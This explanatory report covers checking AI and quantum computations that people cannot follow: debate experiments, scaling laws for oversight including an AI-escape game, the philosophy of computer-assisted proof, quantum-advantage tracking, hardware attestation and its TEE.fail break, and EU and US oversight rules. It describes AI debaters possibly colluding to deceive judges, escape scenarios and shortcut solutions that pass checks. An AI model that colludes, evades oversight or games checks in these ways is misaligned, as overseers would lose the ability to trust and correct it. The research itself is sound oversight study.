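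Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018, a method in which two models argue for different answers and a person or weaker model judges between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. In earlier experiments, debate had clear benefits mainly when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, so some of the gain may have come from the debaters quoting useful passages.

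Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that advantage in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to programming problems or visual puzzles, and could see the whole problem. The stronger model argued for its own answer in both conditions, and the debate condition added a critic that could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairs.

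Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges checked much less once they had a critic, and treated its objections as testimony. This resembles automation bias in people. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement. The conditions for debate to help are still a hypothesis, because only five pairs were tested and the three that succeeded also had the most capable models.

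Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both people and AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, one true and one false. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Significant change? |
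|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People started below 50% in part because the study design required about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. After the debate, their accuracy was only modestly better than guessing. In a separate group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and a single adviser does not. But the two groups' final scores differ by only about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15, and the debate group had more room to improve.

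Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion afterwards didn't raise it further. In panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. Panels of different models didn't show this pattern.

How far can such methods stretch as the overseen model gets stronger? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this using four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability:

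| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden player in Mafia, a game of deception | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 59% of the time. Success rates fell further as the capability gap widened.

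Debate did best partly because the debaters oppose each other, so making both stronger doesn't necessarily make the judge's task harder. This advantage would disappear if they cooperated to deceive the judge, which Engels and colleagues did not test. The games are also much simpler than real oversight, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that, before relying on a critic, people test whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. The first test needs problems with known answers. It is unclear who could establish that a critic is better than the judge for research proposals, where the best model on the TASTE benchmark agreed with experts only 60% of the time.

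### Can a reliable process replace understanding?

Philosophers have long argued about whether people can know something from a computation they can't follow. The *four-colour theorem* states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases and using a computer to check them.

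Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. Nobody could do this for the cases the computer handled, so belief in the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence that the computer worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has to change the concept of proof.

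Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician. Simon first publishes brilliant proofs that others can check. He later announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and his colleagues accept them because "Simon says." Tymoczko thought that people have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon, but that both groups are appealing to authority.

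The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability matters for checking a proof but isn't part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken used a new way to check an ordinary proof. Mathematicians already relied on one another's work without repeating it, and computers gave them a new kind of authority to rely on. Teller's reply settles whether the argument counts as a proof, but people still need a reason to trust the check. For the Riemann hypothesis, that reason came from several proof checkers and a short formal statement that people could read.

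In 2009, Paul Humphreys described the problem more generally. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result, as with a long calculation they haven't read yet. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those steps. A large neural network is probably essentially opaque to people, because no one could follow billions of multiplications.

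Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that a person can be justified in believing a result without seeing inside the process that produced it. They drew on *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how it works. Durán and Formanek listed four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable: tests of the program against known solutions and measurements, checks that results hold up when assumptions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

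Their argument explains why it is reasonable to trust a weather model that forecasters have compared with thousands of days of real weather, but it is harder to apply when the tests cover only easier problems. Suppose a solver correctly answers 1,000 problems sampled at random from those small enough to recompute. Its error rate on such problems is then below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the solver next answers a problem too large to recompute, someone has to decide whether the same process produced that answer.

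Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. The new computation can be described as "this solver at work", which has a perfect record, or as "this solver on large problems", which has no record. Reliabilism has no rule for choosing between these descriptions. Simon's colleagues had the same difficulty, because they had checked only the proofs short enough to follow.

In Qedma's magnet experiment, two classical calculations agreed for about 12 cycles, then diverged and drifted towards impossible values. Someone who had seen only those cycles would have had no evidence of a problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that AI judges miss faulty solutions when the problems are beyond their ability, so a judge's record on problems it can solve overstates its reliability on harder ones.

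A solver's record can mislead in a similar way. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* describes a shortcut in which a model found a number by *bisection*, repeatedly halving the range that contains it, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. The answer and every step were correct, so reviewing the steps would have found nothing wrong. But the success was no evidence that the model could do the analysis, which it would need for a problem where bisection doesn't work.

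Two of Durán and Formanek's four sources, known solutions and past successes, cover only the small problems here. Experimenters can still change the conditions of a large computation, as Barron and colleagues did when they varied the noise in their quantum processor, but this doesn't reveal errors that stay the same when the conditions change. Expert knowledge could make up for these limits by explaining why success on small problems should carry over to large ones.

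Experts can explain why a proof checker stays reliable on proofs too long for people to check. It applies the same fixed rules to every step, and con-leche's proof of soundness covers proofs of any length. Theory predicts that a quantum processor without error correction becomes less reliable as computations get longer, because more gates bring more errors. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models, so a good record on problems people can check gives only weak support for an answer to one they can't.

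## Who carries out the check, and who answers for it

A good verifier needs access to the evidence and a reason to look for mistakes, and few parties have both. Suppose a bank uses a routing service to rent a quantum processor, which estimates the losses on its loans. Six parties could check the estimate:

| Verifier | What it can see | What it can test | Its interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
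| Router's operator | The request, the available solvers and their answers | One solver against another | Keeping the customer at the lowest cost to itself |
| Solver's maker | Error rates, failed runs, the inside of the machine or model | Noise, smaller cases, repeat runs | Selling the solver |
| Customer | The original question and, later, the consequences | Whether the answer fits the question and the facts | Bears much of the loss from a wrong answer |
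| Independent tester | Whatever the contract allows | Hardware, designs and sample answers | Depends on who pays |
| Research community | Whatever the maker publishes | Published claims, using rival methods | Reputation, and sometimes a competing product |
| Regulator | Records it can demand | Mostly procedures | Public safety, with limited staff |

### The company that runs the router

In *Heterogeneous Hybrid Compute*, Strangeworks says that it recommends a solver for each part of a problem, that the customer makes the final decision, and that the platform shows the reasoning.

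Strangeworks also formulates the problem, operates the platform and reviews the results with the customer. It tells customers they don't need their own quantum or optimisation experts, but a customer without such experts would struggle to challenge a recommendation. The company says most workloads today do better on classical or quantum-inspired solvers, which suggests it doesn't push quantum hardware on everyone. It gives no figures for how often customers overrule it.

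An operator can also withhold information about an answer from customers. For example, Anthropic planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling them.

### Makers and their rivals

A solver's maker has the best evidence about it and the most to gain from a favourable result. Even a maker that tries hard to find faults may stop looking too early. Before publishing its 56-qubit peaked circuit, BlueQubit tried an attack on it and reported that the circuit's disguises held. Kremer and Dupuis later broke the circuit with a more elaborate version of that attack.

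Kremer and Dupuis work for IBM, and BlueQubit had run the circuit on a processor made by Quantinuum, an IBM competitor. IBM therefore stood to gain from the refutation, but this doesn't weaken it, because anyone who knew the planted string could compare it with the one Kremer and Dupuis found.

### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

The Quantum Advantage Tracker gives rivals a public place to challenge claims of quantum advantage. IBM, the Flatiron Institute (a non-profit research centre), BlueQubit and Algorithmiq released it, according to Quantum Campus' *Quantum Advantage Tracker*. Algorithmiq's 2025 press release, *Quantum computers model complexity of materials in significant step towards quantum advantage*, describes the tracker as "overseen by the academic community", although three of the four founders are companies with products to sell. Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Benchmarking quantum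 advantage* lists 18 participating institutions, many of them universities and public laboratories. Of these, only IBM sells quantum processors.

The tracker accepts three kinds of claim, each with its own rule for comparing answers:

- **Estimated numbers** need rigorous error bars.
- **Variational problems** ask for the lowest possible energy of a system. No quantum state can have less than that, so if two teams report energies of −10.2 and −10.4, the second is closer to the truth. The submitter must show that the reported energy belongs to a possible state.
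- **Classically verifiable problems** have a known answer or a witness that is easy to check, like the planted string in a peaked circuit.

Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Submit your quantum advantage candidate* asks for the problem files, a description of the method, the evidence, the hardware and the running time. Independent reviewers discuss each submission publicly on GitHub and can ask for a comparison with another classical method. They may list a problem as an "active candidate" for quantum advantage, keep it pending or include it as a baseline for comparison. An active candidate becomes "superseded" if a classical method later matches its performance.

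A quantum computer's lead over classical methods can disappear quickly. For one peaked circuit with 49 qubits, the Quantum Advantage Tracker lists 633 seconds on an IBM processor plus 197 seconds of classical processing. BlueQubit's classical method took 2,400 seconds, so the quantum computer was ahead until IBM researchers found the answer in 38 seconds on one GPU. IBM's blog post *Quantum Advantage Tracker* describes a larger circuit that took the processor under 12 minutes in December 2025, when classical methods were estimated to need almost four months. By February, new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's circuits in times ranging from a few seconds to an hour.

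Rivals can settle a dispute about a planted string because they all know when they have found it. Estimated numbers are harder. The Quantum Advantage Tracker lists these values for three echo circuits, similar to the one that Barron and colleagues studied:

| Method | 49 qubits, 648 gates | 49 qubits, 1,296 gates | 70 qubits, 1,872 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM processors | 0.824 | 0.649 to 0.662 | 0.673 |
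| Monte Carlo method on a laptop | 0.808 | 0.619 | 0.614 |
| Tensor network, no rescaling | 0.822 | 0.882 | 0.874 |
| Tensor network, rescaled | Not listed | 0.943 | 0.952 |

All the methods roughly agree on the easiest circuit, but on the largest one, their answers range from 0.614 to 0.952. None of the entries has the error bounds the rules require, so the tracker can show that the methods disagree but not which of them is right.

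Public review also depends on volunteers. IBM reported 30 submissions in its post, few enough for experts to examine closely, and the doped Clifford circuits and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis both attracted determined checkers. Nobody would volunteer to check a bank's loan estimate, even if the bank were willing to publish it.

### DARPA's test of the vendors

A government can pay for access that volunteers don't get. In its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, the US defence research agency DARPA is testing whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. The programme has three stages:

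| Stage | What the company does | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| A | Describes a plausible design | $1 million |
| B | Sets out its research plan, the risks and the prototypes needed | $15 million |
| C | Works with a government team that tests whether the machine can be built as designed and run as intended | $300 million |

*DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C in October. IBM (2026) says independent experts will test its hardware, systems engineering and architecture.

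DARPA tries to keep the testers independent. Its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a set of answers for applicants, warns that an organisation paid to test may be unable to enter the programme as a builder. Testers must also follow strict rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. But DARPA measures computational value in dollars and expects each company to describe how it would calculate that value, so the companies help define the standard they must meet.

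Testers get access because they keep what they learn confidential, which limits what others can learn. DARPA reports its findings to other parts of the US government. Companies may publish their own data, but the public mostly sees which stage a company has reached. Even this information can be misleading, because DARPA removes companies from its list while they wait for their next contract.

The programme tests machines and plans, not the answers customers receive. A processor that passes Stage C could still give the bank a wrong figure if someone left out part of the loan portfolio.

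### What a record must hold

If the bank wants an outsider to check its estimate a year later, somebody has to save the evidence now. An earlier version of the tracker's instructions, Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Submit Your Quantum Advantage Claim*, is a useful model. It asks for the circuit file, hardware, running times, logs, calibration routines and the exact version of the code, and it tells submitters not to delete earlier claims. A routed answer needs a fuller record, because an outsider may also want to check the router's choice:

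| Item | What an outsider can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The original question and the problem as formulated | Find a missing or invented rule |
| The solvers considered and the router's prediction for each | Judge whether the router chose well |
| The solver used and its exact version | Tell apart models that ran under the same name |
| The device's calibration at the time | Estimate the fidelity, since error rates drift |
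| Random seeds, or the raw measurements | Repeat a randomised calculation or reanalyse its output |
| Every check, its threshold and its result | Find out how many attempts failed first |

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so using the same seed again gives the same random choices. Quantum measurements have no seed, so the record has to include the measured bit strings. For an AI model, even the same seed may not reproduce an answer word for word, because different chips can round numbers differently.

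Failed attempts matter because each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check. If a check passes 5% of wrong answers, an operator who submits 20 independent wrong answers has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A record that showed only the successful attempt would make the check look far stronger than it was.

An operator who can't publish confidential data can publish a hash of the record when writing it and show the full record to an auditor later. The auditor can then confirm that nobody has changed the record since, but not that it was true when the operator wrote it.

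### Proving which solver ran

*Hardware attestation* lets the customer check which software and model the server loaded without relying on the operator's word. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the server's chip. When the server loads a model, the protected hardware computes a hash of the software and the model file. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash, which prevents the operator from reusing an old signature. The customer then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and the hash against the one the model's developer has published. The protected software also has to sign each answer, or the operator could substitute another model's output.

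This causes little slowdown. In 2024 the company Phala measured less than 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. However, attestation protects poorly against someone with physical access to the machine, which the operator of a routing service may have. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD servers.

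A *cryptographic proof of inference* doesn't require trust in the chip. The model's developer first publishes a short commitment that fixes the model's numerical weights without revealing them. The server then produces a proof that the committed model returns this output for this input. To forge a proof, the server would have to break the underlying cryptography.

The drawback is the computation needed to produce the proof. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and a verifier could check it in seconds. Running the model normally takes around a second or less, so producing the proof took roughly a thousand times as long. Newer systems are probably faster, but the leading models are also much larger.

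Once the server has committed to all its answers, a customer could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample. A few hundred proofs would probably expose a server that used the wrong model for 1% of answers. If each proof takes a thousand times as much computation as running the model, proving one answer in a thousand would roughly double the total.

Neither method works for qubits. A signature from a quantum processor's control computer can show which instructions it sent, but not how the qubits responded. The customer would need a protocol such as certified randomness, which tests for quantum behaviour directly.

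### The EU's duties on logging and oversight

The EU's AI Act places duties for "high-risk" AI systems mainly on *providers*, which develop the systems or put their name on them, and *deployers*, which use them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. For AI covered by existing product laws, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator, gives the date as 2 August 2028. A quantum processor running a fixed circuit probably isn't an AI system under the Act, but an AI model that uses the processor's output to assess borrowers could be high-risk.

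Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but that minimum may end years before a loan defaults. The Act doesn't generally require a log detailed enough to repeat a computation.

Article 14, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the people overseeing a system to be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system.

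The best argument that a deployer can meet these duties without recomputing starts with their wording, which doesn't mention repeating the calculation and applies them only "as appropriate and proportionate". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's introductory explanation, refers to people overseeing how a system functions. Where lawmakers wanted people to check a particular result, they said so. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Since nobody can work through a large neural network by hand, a duty to do so would ban much of what the Act sets out to regulate.

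The opposing argument is that, given the purpose of oversight, a person who can only accept the answer or switch off the system isn't overseeing it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the requirement that oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise the risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer can't detect unexpected performance without some independent idea of what to expect, and has no good reason to use the override button if a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

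The first argument fits the text better, and it can work in practice, for example with a credit model. The overseer can check the borrower's data, test whether irrelevant changes alter the score, and compare past scores with missed payments. These methods protect much less when the answer is a single prediction with no comparable past cases. A deployer might then satisfy the wording of Article 14 with an overseer who has almost no chance of noticing a mistake.

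### US guidance on banks' models

In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should validate their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Validation includes examining a model's design and assumptions, comparing its output with real outcomes, and monitoring it over time. Banks should also have "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent and influential enough to get the model changed. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the vendor withholds the code.

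The guidance isn't enforceable, so regulators can't penalise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, but regulators expect banks to decide on suitable controls for them. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about such models.

A router's choice of solver could therefore determine whether the guidance applies. The guidance would cover a statistical model that estimates loan losses, and presumably a quantum processor used for the same kind of estimate, but not a language model asked for the same figure.

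The guidance seems to allow models within its scope to be validated without recomputing their results. When examining the theory behind a model is impractical, it suggests using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. A bank with thousands of loans can also compare predicted losses with actual ones.

A sceptic could reply that experts can't effectively challenge a figure if they can't tell that it is wrong. Comparison with another model may miss an error that both share, and the guidance itself warns about models that rely on common assumptions or data. Actual losses are good evidence about ordinary years, but there are almost no outcomes against which to check a model of a once-in-fifty-years crisis.

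The sceptic is right about the crisis model, but the guidance offers a partial remedy. When a bank has to use a model before finishing its validation, the guidance recommends telling users about the model's limitations and considering limits on its use or closer monitoring. A bank could take similar precautions with a model that nobody can fully validate, such as holding enough capital to survive a badly wrong estimate.
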